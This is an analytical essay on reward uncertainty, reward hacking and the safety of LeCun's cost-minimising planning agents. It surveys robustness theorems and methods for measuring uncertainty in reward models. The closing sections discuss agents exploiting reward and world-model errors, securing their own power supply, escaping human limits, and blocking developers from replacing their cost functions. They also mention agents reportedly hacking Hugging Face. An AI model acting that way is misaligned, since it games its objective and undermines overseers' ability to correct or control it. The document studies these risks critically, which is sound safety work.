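An appendix to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, separates ignorance about the reward from noise in choices. If Y is 1 when a person picks A over B and 0 otherwise, and θ stands for the unknown reward function, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|θ]) + E[Var(Y|θ)]

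The first term of the sum is epistemic uncertainty, and the second is the randomness that would remain even if we knew the reward function. Suppose the person follows the Luce rule and chooses between A and B, where B is worth 0. If A is equally likely to be worth +4 or −4, the person will pick it either 98% or 2% of the time. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.232 is epistemic. If A is certainly worth 0 as well, the total is still 0.25, but none of it is epistemic. The predicted choice is fifty-fifty in both cases, but a few comparisons would almost settle A's value in the first, while we would learn nothing from them in the second.

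A posterior over reward functions also describes how errors in different scores are correlated, which separate ranges for each score do not. Suppose two answers have the same unknown value, either +4 or −4. Based on their separate ranges, one could be 8 units better than the other, but under the posterior they are equally good. Developers can also overestimate uncertainty when they train several reward models and measure it by how much the scores differ. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a model's predicted preferences, so models that agree on every comparison can still give very different scores. *RewardUQ* avoids this in its ensembles with a training term that keeps scores centred near zero.

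### What maximum-entropy policies protect against

Eysenbach and Levine proved that a maximum-entropy policy is the best policy for one particular kind of doubt about the reward. Suppose an adversary sees the agent's policy and then chooses the true reward from the set

r′(a) = r(a) − β log q(a)

where q can be any probability distribution over actions. The adversary wants to make the agent's average reward as low as possible. The added term averages −β Σ π(a) log q(a), which is β times a code length and is smallest when q = π. It then equals β times the policy's entropy. The worst-case reward is therefore expected reward plus β times entropy, exactly what a maximum-entropy agent maximises.

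In their example, two actions have written rewards of 2 and 1. At β = 1, the maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time, and the worst the adversary can do is make both actions worth 2.31. An agent that always takes the better action is guaranteed a reward of only 2, because the adversary can put the whole bonus on the other action.

This protection is limited because the bonus never lowers the reward. Probabilities never exceed 1, so −log q(a) is never negative. With a finite number of actions, every reward in the set is at least as high as the written reward for every action. The set excludes the hack from the previous section, which had a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of −5. It also excludes every other case in which the proxy overstates the reward for any action, and those are the cases that cause reward hacking.

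A later version of the theorem, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, gives the adversary a budget ε. For a single decision at β = 1, the true reward r̃ must satisfy

log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

No action can then be worth less than its written reward by more than ε. But covering the hack requires an ε of at least 17, and the guaranteed reward falls by the same amount. (The theorem equates the worst case with the maximum-entropy objective for some positive ε. For a single decision, the worst case is that objective minus ε, so the two are equal only when ε is zero.)

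Raising the temperature makes the set smaller. If the true reward exceeds the written one by the same amount for both actions, that amount must be at least 0.69 at β = 1 and at least 1.39 at β = 2. An appendix to the paper calls this result somewhat surprising, but warns that a policy robust to every reward would often have to do nothing.

A KL penalty offers more protection, because the same calculation then includes the reference distribution:

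r′(x) = r(x) − β log(q(x)/π0(x))

The true reward can now be lower than the proxy by as much as β log(1/π0(x)). For the hack, which the original model produces once in 10,000 outputs, the limit is 9.2β. A similar argument gives a lower bound for any true reward:

average true reward ≥ J − β log E[exp((proxy − true)/β)]

where J is the KL-penalised objective and E averages over the original model's outputs. In the hacking example, the bound is −0.69 at β = 2 and −4.9 at β = 1, compared with actual averages of −0.14 and −4.7. The guarantee is real but gives little comfort when a large error meets a low temperature.

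*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* tests its reward theorem on four simulated control tasks. The maximum-entropy agent did well under the worst reward in the set, and an ordinary agent did not. Since that worst case is the maximum-entropy objective written in another form, the test mainly confirms that training worked. The tests of changes in the environment are more informative. When a robot had to insert a peg into a hole that had moved slightly, both agents succeeded almost every time. When the hole had moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the goal. Both agents failed when the hole had moved farther.

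A designer who can list the plausible rewards can use the theorem more directly, by looking for one written reward whose set contains them all. The paper tested this on ten problems, each with five actions and five possible rewards. On average, the method achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for optimising the lowest listed reward for each action. The method also protects against a generous proxy, provided the list includes the true reward.

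### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, produces such a list from the reward the designer wrote. It treats this reward as evidence of what the designer intended rather than as the goal itself.

The method assumes that the designer had particular test environments in mind and tended to choose a reward that led to good behaviour there. If w is the intended reward and w̃ is the written one, then

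P(w̃|w) = exp(V(w̃, w)/β)/Z(w)

V(w̃, w) is the value, judged by the intended reward w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test environments. This is the Luce rule again, with possible written rewards as the options. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over intended rewards:

P(w|w̃) ∝ P(w̃|w) P(w)

Suppose a designer tests a robot in places with grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward that gives lava a value of 0 because no lava was present. Intended rewards that differ only in the value of lava give all behaviour in the tests the same scores, so they explain the written reward equally well, and the posterior for the value of lava is the same as the prior. If the robot later finds lava on the shortest route, it won't treat the written 0 as evidence that lava is harmless, but what it does next depends on how it plans under uncertainty. If the prior makes lava equally likely to be good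 or bad, a robot that uses the average reward will ignore the danger, as in the choice between A and B, while one that plans for bad cases will go round the lava.

The method takes a lot of computation because the normaliser Z(w) is a sum over every reward the designer could have written, and each term requires working out how the robot would behave under that reward. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there are ten billion rewards, so practical versions sum over a small sample of them.

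Z(w) differs between intended rewards, so leaving it out would change the answer. Suppose the designer could have written either of two rewards, which lead to behaviours X and Y, and chose the one that leads to X. Under the first possible intention, X and Y are both worth 5. Under the second, X is worth 3 and Y is worth 0. At β = 1 with equal priors, the first intention has a probability of 88% if Z(w) is left out, but only 34% if it is included. A designer who valued X and Y equally would have had no reason to prefer X, so the choice is better evidence for the second intention.

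The method can't represent doubts about features nobody included. If the robot's sensors record lava as a kind of red soil, its posterior will show no uncertainty about lava. The result also depends on β, which here describes how carefully the designer chose the reward, and we can't infer β from one written reward.

### Measuring uncertainty in large reward models

Nobody can calculate a full posterior over everything a large neural network might have learned. A cheaper approach keeps most of the network fixed and calculates a posterior only for the last step, which turns a list of numbers describing the answer, z, into a reward. In *RewardUQ*'s version, the uncertainty for an answer is

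u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ

The sum covers the training comparisons between answers 1 and 2, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Uncertainty is low in directions where the compared answers often differed. Suppose λ is 1 and the answers in each of 99 pairs differ by one unit in politeness but not in their use of tables. The uncertainty per unit is then 0.1 for politeness and 1 for tables. Adding more comparisons wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about tables if both answers in every pair contained one.

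*RewardUQ* compared this method with three others. One trains several small networks on the same fixed z, another trains several sets of small adjustments throughout the model, and the last randomly switches off parts of a model trained with DPO. The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but no more than 4 billion for the two methods that needed the most compute. The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a set of comparisons for evaluating reward models.

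They counted a prediction as confident if the reward ranges of the two answers didn't overlap. Their main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones. The last-step posterior did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. Starting from a model already trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method, at least for the two methods that keep z fixed. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

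All four methods gave reasonably calibrated ranges, but the test penalises only ranges that are too narrow, so a model that always gave a range of 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. The comparison deliberately left out policy training, so it doesn't show which method best prevents reward hacking.

### An energy for each possible score

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, use an energy function to correct the scores of an existing reward model. Their energy belongs to a score for a given output:

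p(r|e) = exp(f(e, r))/Z(e)

Here e is the reward model's internal description of a prompt and response, r is a possible score, and the energy is −f. The method has four steps:

1. Score the answers in a set of human comparisons with the existing reward model, and discard the pairs where it prefers the answer that people rejected. This removes about 25% of the data.
2. Add a little random noise to each remaining score, and draw 768 alternative scores from a wide bell curve around the original.
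3. Train a small network f to distinguish the slightly altered score from the alternatives. This avoids calculating Z.
4. For a new response, start from the existing model's score, or from a random score between −2 and 2 if the original is outside that range. Then take up to 50 steps towards the most probable score, and use the result as the reward.

In the main tests, the reward model had only 44 million parameters and the added network about one million. On one benchmark, accuracy in choosing between a harmless and a harmful answer rose from 52.1% to 58.1%, and accuracy on helpfulness rose from 48.6% to 53.0%. On RewardBench, the average rose from 55.1% to 56.2%, but the result for ordinary chat fell from 81.0% to 78.2%. The safety result rose from 40.9% to 42.4%, which is worse than guessing. The method took about twice as long as the original model, while an ensemble of three models took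 three times as long.

Lochab and Zhang also used the corrected scores to fine-tune a language model, with a much larger reward model standing in for the true reward. Their method reached a higher true reward than the original reward model or the ensembles, and the true reward began to decline later in training. However, training eventually led to reward hacking with every method.

The function p(r|e) is a probability distribution over the possible scores of a given output, not over outputs. Its probabilities sum to one for every output, even an absurd one, so it doesn't specify how often a system should produce that output. The tilted distribution uses only each output's most probable score. Two outputs with the same most probable score therefore get the same adjustment, even if one has a much wider spread of possible scores.

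The spread also doesn't directly measure ignorance about human preferences. The network learns from the original model's scores, so an error the model makes consistently will look like a confident judgement. Discarding the pairs where the model disagreed with people also removes some of the best evidence of its mistakes. Lochab and Zhang found an average variance of 3.14 for chat and 1.58 for reasoning, which they attribute to the wider range of acceptable chat answers. If they are right, the spread reflects real variety in what counts as good, and more data wouldn't remove it.

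### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a different warning sign for best-of-N sampling. They train a small network, called a predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal description of typical answers. If the predictor does badly on a new answer, the answer is probably unlike those it learned from. The method then picks the answer with the highest value of

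reward − λ × (prediction error)²

Reinforcement-learning researchers had used the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage agents to explore, but Yu and colleagues used it as a penalty.

They trained the predictor on a language model's answers to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They then sampled N answers from the same model for each question in three benchmarks, with N up to 512. The table gives the share of selected answers that were correct, first at the best-performing N and then at N = 512.

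| Selection by | School maths | Harder maths | Varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school maths. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty there did more than correct an otherwise useful reward. The penalty may partly detect formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong solution that lacked the required answer format, and the penalty lowered that score. Yu and colleagues think the missing format was probably the reason. A rule that only rejected badly formatted answers would be a useful comparison.

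Their other tests show that the predictor can be too weak or too strong. Larger predictors halved the error on the internal descriptions but selected fewer correct answers, apparently because they also reproduced unusual answers well. Predicting the reward model's own descriptions also worked better than predicting the output of a random network, with 81.0% against 74.9% on school maths at N = 512 and the same penalty strength.

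### Using uncertainty during training

Training can make an unreliable reward more influential. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, while a long one full of buzzwords gets 20. The group average is 9, so training discourages the good answer, with an adjusted score of −0.15, and strongly encourages the bad one, with 1.66.

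Their reward model estimates a range for each score instead of a single number. They adjust the ranges on held-out data so that about 90% of the actual ratings fall inside them. During training, a wide range counts as noise, and each adjusted score becomes

(S/(S + Nᵢ)) × (rᵢ − average)/√S

Nᵢ is the noise variance for answer i, and S is the group's variance in reward after subtracting the average noise. If the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others, the long answer's adjusted score falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the good answer's score becomes −0.22, slightly worse than before, because the unreliable reward of 20 still counts fully in the group average.

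Pan and colleagues tested how well their ranges identify reliable scores. For each of three datasets, they kept the half of the test examples with the narrowest ranges and measured how much of the variation in ratings the reward model explained. Their method explained 54%, 79% and 99%, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. They also state in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but in these experiments they only predicted ratings and didn't train a policy.

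The 90% guarantee applies to new examples that resemble the held-out data. Fine-tuning changes the answers, so it can weaken the guarantee just when hacks begin to appear. The ranges also come from the variation in ratings, so they can reflect how much people disagree about poems without reflecting the model's lack of training data on a new kind of legal document.

### Choosing well without knowing the reward

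Some uncertainty about the reward doesn't matter, because resolving it wouldn't change which answer the system chooses. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a system can learn to select a good answer from a base model's samples. Every answer is either good or bad, and for each prompt the base model has at least probability γ of producing a good one. If γ is 10%, about 46 samples will include a good answer 99% of the time. The system then has to find it, using what it learned from labelled answers to other prompts.

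The difficulty depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. This is the largest number of answer pairs, each with a prompt and exactly one good answer, for which the possible reward functions allow every combination of good answers. They prove that the system can learn to select good answers, to any desired reliability, if and only if this number is finite. Their procedure learns to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among the samples.

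This can be much easier than learning the reward. Suppose everyone agrees on which of two translations is more accurate, but each client has an unknown minimum standard. No reward model can reliably learn from other clients' data which translations a new client would accept. But whenever one translation is acceptable and another isn't, the acceptable one is more accurate. The alignment dimension is therefore zero, and choosing the most accurate sample gives an acceptable translation whenever the samples include one.

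A developer can't estimate every client's standard first, and the task doesn't require it. The theory helps less with reward hacking, because it assumes that the labels are error-free and that the candidate samples come from the same base model as the training examples.

### Is unfamiliarity a good sign of error?

Yu and colleagues' results support the idea that a reward model makes worse mistakes on unfamiliar answers. A developer might go further and use an answer's probability density under the training data as a general measure of reliability, taking a low density as a warning and a high one to mean that the reward is safe to use.

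The most probable output may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. A language model can give a high probability to a short phrase repeated many times, although people rarely write that way. Yu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring how well a network predicts an answer's internal description instead of using the answer's probability.

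Familiar answers can also have unreliable rewards. If people often mark flattering answers as better, flattery will be common in the training data, and the reward model will overrate it with high confidence. Plentiful data also doesn't help where no comparison links two kinds of text, as with the earlier poems and emails. The last-step posterior in *RewardUQ* could detect that missing link, since it depends on differences between compared answers, but it wouldn't detect the problem with flattery, because people did prefer the flattering answers.

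Conversely, an unfamiliar answer may be excellent. A network trained on standard proofs would rate a correct proof by a new method as unusual, even though a proof checker could confirm it with certainty. Penalizing unfamiliarity is most useful when good answers are common and nobody can check the unusual ones.

The warning sign may also weaken when a system optimises against it. Yu and colleagues only selected among answers that an unchanged language model had written. If developers trained a model on the penalised reward, training would favour any answers that the reward model overrated and the predictor happened to reproduce well, because those answers would get a high reward and a small penalty.

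## Planning agents that minimise a cost

The methods so far either turn scores into probabilities or use the scores to choose among a model's samples. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed an agent that searches directly for the plan with the lowest energy, without assigning probabilities to plans. It therefore needs no partition function or temperature, but it also has no reference distribution to steer it away from strange plans to which its cost function wrongly assigns a low cost.

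### How the agent plans

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent made of separate modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A cost module gives each state s an energy C(s), which LeCun also describes as the agent's "discomfort". The agent plans in five steps:

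1. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
3. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the sum of the scores is the plan's total energy.
4. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, repeating steps 2 and 3 until it settles on a low-energy plan.
5. The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

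Engineers call this model-predictive control, and it dates back decades. What differs in LeCun's version is that the agent learns the world model and part of the cost from data. The cost has two parts:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ are intrinsic costs, which designers fix in advance. A robot might have intrinsic costs for a low battery, excessive force and the pain of people nearby. The TCⱼ make up the critic, a trained network that predicts future intrinsic costs so that the agent can consider what happens after its last planned step. To train the critic, the agent compares the critic's prediction for a state in memory with the intrinsic cost recorded some time after that state. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the current task.

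Long tasks need plans at several levels. LeCun's lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) give the example of travelling from an office in New York to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris by planning to go to the airport. Distance to the airport then becomes the cost for the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. LeCun's 2022 paper doesn't explain how the configurator would learn to divide a task in this way, and calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

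### Energy without probability

In LeCun and Manyika's 2026 interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun explains that the design avoids probabilities because nobody knows how to calculate a useful distribution over all possible video frames. The world model therefore predicts an abstract description of the future that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the ripples on a pond. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

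Low energy in the world model means that a future is compatible with what the agent has seen, while low energy in the cost module means that a state is desirable. A car crash can have low energy in the world model and high energy in the cost module. The agent therefore has to keep the two energies separate, just as an active-inference agent needs separate distributions for what it predicts and what it prefers.

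### Minimising compared with sampling

Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine through a busy ward or around the outside of the building. Its task cost is the delivery time in minutes. A second cost term, multiplied by a weight w, is 1 if the robot moves through a crowd.

| Route | Minutes | Crowd cost | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
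| Around the outside | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The robot goes through the ward if w is below 4 and around the outside if w is above 4. Multiplying both totals by ten never changes the choice, whereas in a system that samples plans it has the same effect as dividing the temperature β by ten. But rescaling only one term can reverse the choice. If a programmer measures time in seconds and leaves w at 10, the totals become 130 and 360, and the robot goes through the ward. Minimising removes the need to choose a temperature, but designers still must decide how much each cost matters relative to the others.

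The number of plans of each kind also doesn't affect which one a minimising robot chooses. Suppose w = 10 and β = 1, with one route through the ward and one around the outside. A system that samples in proportion to exp(−energy/β) would go through the ward 0.25% of the time. With 1,000 slightly different routes through the ward, it would do so 71% of the time. The minimising robot goes around the outside in both cases.

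However, the robot would also choose a single plan with a cost of 5.9 over a thousand plans with a cost of 6, even if that plan worked only when the robot timed every movement perfectly. A world model that included small movement errors would correct this, because the fragile plan's average cost would rise.

### Plans with uncertain results

A plan can have several possible results, so the agent needs a rule for combining their costs. LeCun adds variables to the world model to represent what the agent can't predict, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right. The slides suggest planning for either the average or the worst case, and the 2022 paper also suggests combining the average cost with its variance.

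Suppose a safe plan costs 6 for certain, while a risky one is equally likely to cost 2 or 8.

| Rule | Safe plan | Risky plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 6 | 2 | Risky |
| Average | 6 | 5 | Risky |
| Worst case | 6 | 8 | Safe |
| Average + 0.05 × variance | 6 | 5.45 | Risky |
| The same rule, with all costs multiplied by 10 | 60 | 95 | Safe |

The last two rows show that rescaling the total cost can matter. Multiplying every cost by ten multiplies the average by ten but the variance by a hundred. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid this.

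An agent would follow the best-case rule if it minimised energy over the unpredictable variables as well as its own actions. It would then plan as if it could choose how those variables turn out, which is the same mistake that results from exact inference. In LeCun's design the actor explores both kinds of variable, so designers have to make sure that it minimises over only its actions.

To produce a range of possible futures, the agent samples the unpredictable variables from a distribution formed by exponentiating an energy. It assigns probabilities to these variables but not to its plans.

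### Safety rules as cost terms

LeCun's slides divide the agent's objectives into a task objective, which measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms that penalise dangerous states. The guardrails apply to every predicted state and at every level of planning. For example, a household robot carrying a knife might have a guardrail that heavily penalises moving quickly near people. The agent checks its guardrails each time it plans, whereas fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour in advance and can fail on an unusual prompt.

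The slides conclude that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a post in which LeCun makes the stronger claim that a system built this way must fulfil the goals people give it and obey the guardrails. But the design guarantees only that the chosen plan breaks no rule in the futures the agent predicted, as judged by its guardrail costs, and only if several other conditions hold.

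An agent will break a guardrail of finite weight if the gain is large enough. If the hospital robot could save up to 60 minutes by breaking a rule, and the smallest violation that matters has a guardrail cost of 0.01, the weight must be more than 6,000 to rule out every such violation. If the possible gain has no limit, no finite weight is enough. A designer could instead make the agent reject any plan that breaks a rule, but the agent then needs a safe fallback for when every plan breaks one. A delivery robot in a corridor can stop, but a car on a motorway needs a different fallback because stopping there is dangerous.

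The weights also have to stay fixed. In the 2022 paper, the configurator adjusts the weights of the intrinsic costs, so a guardrail could lose its influence even if it never changed. If the configurator lowered w from 10 to 3 for an urgent delivery, the robot would go through the ward. LeCun warns that complex adjustments of this kind could make the agent's basic drives hard to control. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov points out that people can also change what motivates the agent only through the configurator.

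A guardrail can only respond to what the world model represents. JEPA is designed to discard details it can't predict, which might include a child's sudden movements. LeCun suggests also training the world model to predict chosen variables so that it keeps information about them, but someone then has to know in advance which variables matter for safety.

The agent also has to consider the futures in which something goes wrong. If each of ten steps has ten possible results, there are ten billion futures, so the agent can check only a sample. That sample can easily miss a rare accident, just as a small sample of outputs can miss a rare hack. The agent accounts for harm after the last planned step only through the critic's estimate, which can be wrong.

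Planning for the worst case avoids relying on a sample, but almost any action could hurt someone, and an agent that rejected all such actions would do almost nothing. A usable rule has to set an acceptable level of risk, which requires probabilities. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposes calculating an upper limit on the probability that an action would violate a safety specification in the current context, and rejecting the action if the risk is too high.

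LeCun's agent doesn't always plan. Planning takes a lot of computation, so the agent also trains a fast policy to imitate its own plans. When it acts on this policy alone, it doesn't use the world model or the cost module, or check its actions against the guardrails. The agent can instead start a search from the policy's suggestion, which restores the check but takes more time.

### When the search finds errors

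A planner searches for states with low costs, including states whose costs are too low by mistake. Without a reference distribution, the rarity of plans that exploit these errors gives no protection. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimated cost that it finds, however strange that plan is and however small its advantage over the next-best plan.

Errors in the world model have the same effect as errors in the cost. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing properly. When the model's predictions were nearly deterministic, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, about as long as an agent that moved at random. More random predictions made the errors harder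 to exploit, and the agent survived for an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. This agent learned a policy instead of planning each move, but a planner searching the same model could exploit the same errors.

LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, including how to avoid bad plans where the model is unreliable. In the 2026 interview, he says that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. He suggests using this for curiosity, with an agent trying actions whose results are uncertain and then correcting its model, and compares this to babies dropping toys from a high chair. An agent near a chemical plant should respond to the same uncertainty by keeping away, so it needs some other way to tell when experimenting is safe.

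Planning with learned models works on simple physical tasks. Meta researchers, including LeCun, reported in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) that robot arms could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. The world model had learned from internet video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, none of it from the laboratories where it was tested. The energy was the distance between the predicted state and a picture of the goal. Choosing each action took about 16 seconds. The researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, so the robot didn't have to divide up the task. The experiments tested whether planning works, so they provide little evidence about guardrails.

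LeCun now works on world models at a start-up, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company had raised $1.03 billion but had no product by June 2026. The article also describes two preprints from LeCun's research circle. One gives a formal proof about JEPA, but its guarantees depend heavily on how developers train the model. The other found that current world models are brittle.

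### What should the fixed costs be?

Even a perfect planner with a perfect world model needs the right costs. Byrnes (2023) objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun gives only brief examples of intrinsic costs and no reason to expect them to produce a controllable or kind agent.

Some of the examples could make an agent harder to control. If a low battery raises the agent's cost and people might refuse to recharge it, a good planner will look for ways to secure its own power supply. Curiosity could also lead it to seek freedom from people who limit its experiments. Designers could remove these drives, but Byrnes argues that the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that control over resources helps with almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell.

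LeCun also suggests costs that reward social behaviour, such as a lower energy when people nearby are happy. Byrnes imagines people watching videos from a robot's cameras and scoring them for company, interaction, joy, praise and pain. A network learns to predict the scores, and designers build the network into the robot as a fixed cost. Suppose the robot straps people into beds and gives them drugs until they constantly thank it. The scene could score ten out of ten for company, interaction, joy and praise, and zero for pain. If pain is subtracted from the sum of the other scores, the total is 40, the highest possible. A pleasant day at work, with scores of 10, 10, 6 and 2 and a pain score of 1, gets 27.

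Better scoring might exclude that scene, but the network would still have to judge situations unlike any in its training videos. The critic has the same problem, because it must estimate the long-term cost of plans that nobody has tried. Byrnes argues that the agent's search makes this problem worse for both. An agent whose network gives good scores to videos of happy people might edit videos itself and find that certain textures score extraordinarily well. Freezing the network prevents the agent from retraining it, but doesn't stop the agent from finding inputs that the network scores wrongly.

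LeCun has responded to concerns of this kind in several places. In the slides, he calls the fear that robots will take over a mistaken projection of human nature, since intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. That is a good reply to anyone who assumes such a desire, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on it, because an agent can seek control as a means to recharge its battery. His argument is much stronger for an agent that can make long plans and use the internet than for a robot arm that plans a few seconds ahead.

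According to the slides, developers will also solve alignment by trial and error in sandboxes (isolated test environments), and designing objectives is comparable to making laws. In an interview reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed "leaky" sandboxes for recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. Trial and error is only safe if the sandbox contains the system, and better sandboxes might well have prevented the damage. But if the agents were following their instructions, the incident also shows how a system can pursue a stated goal in ways its developers didn't want.

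Trial and error also requires developers to change the costs when they find a mistake. According to the 2022 paper, neither learning nor outside intervention must be able to change the intrinsic costs, so that the agent does not drift towards bad behaviour. Developers could still replace the costs between versions, but an agent that predicts this will evaluate the new costs using its current ones. If the new costs would lead to actions that the current ones rate as bad, plans that prevent the change will have lower energy, unless another cost penalises interference with the developers more heavily. Byrnes considers it an open problem to write such a cost for an agent capable of scientific research.
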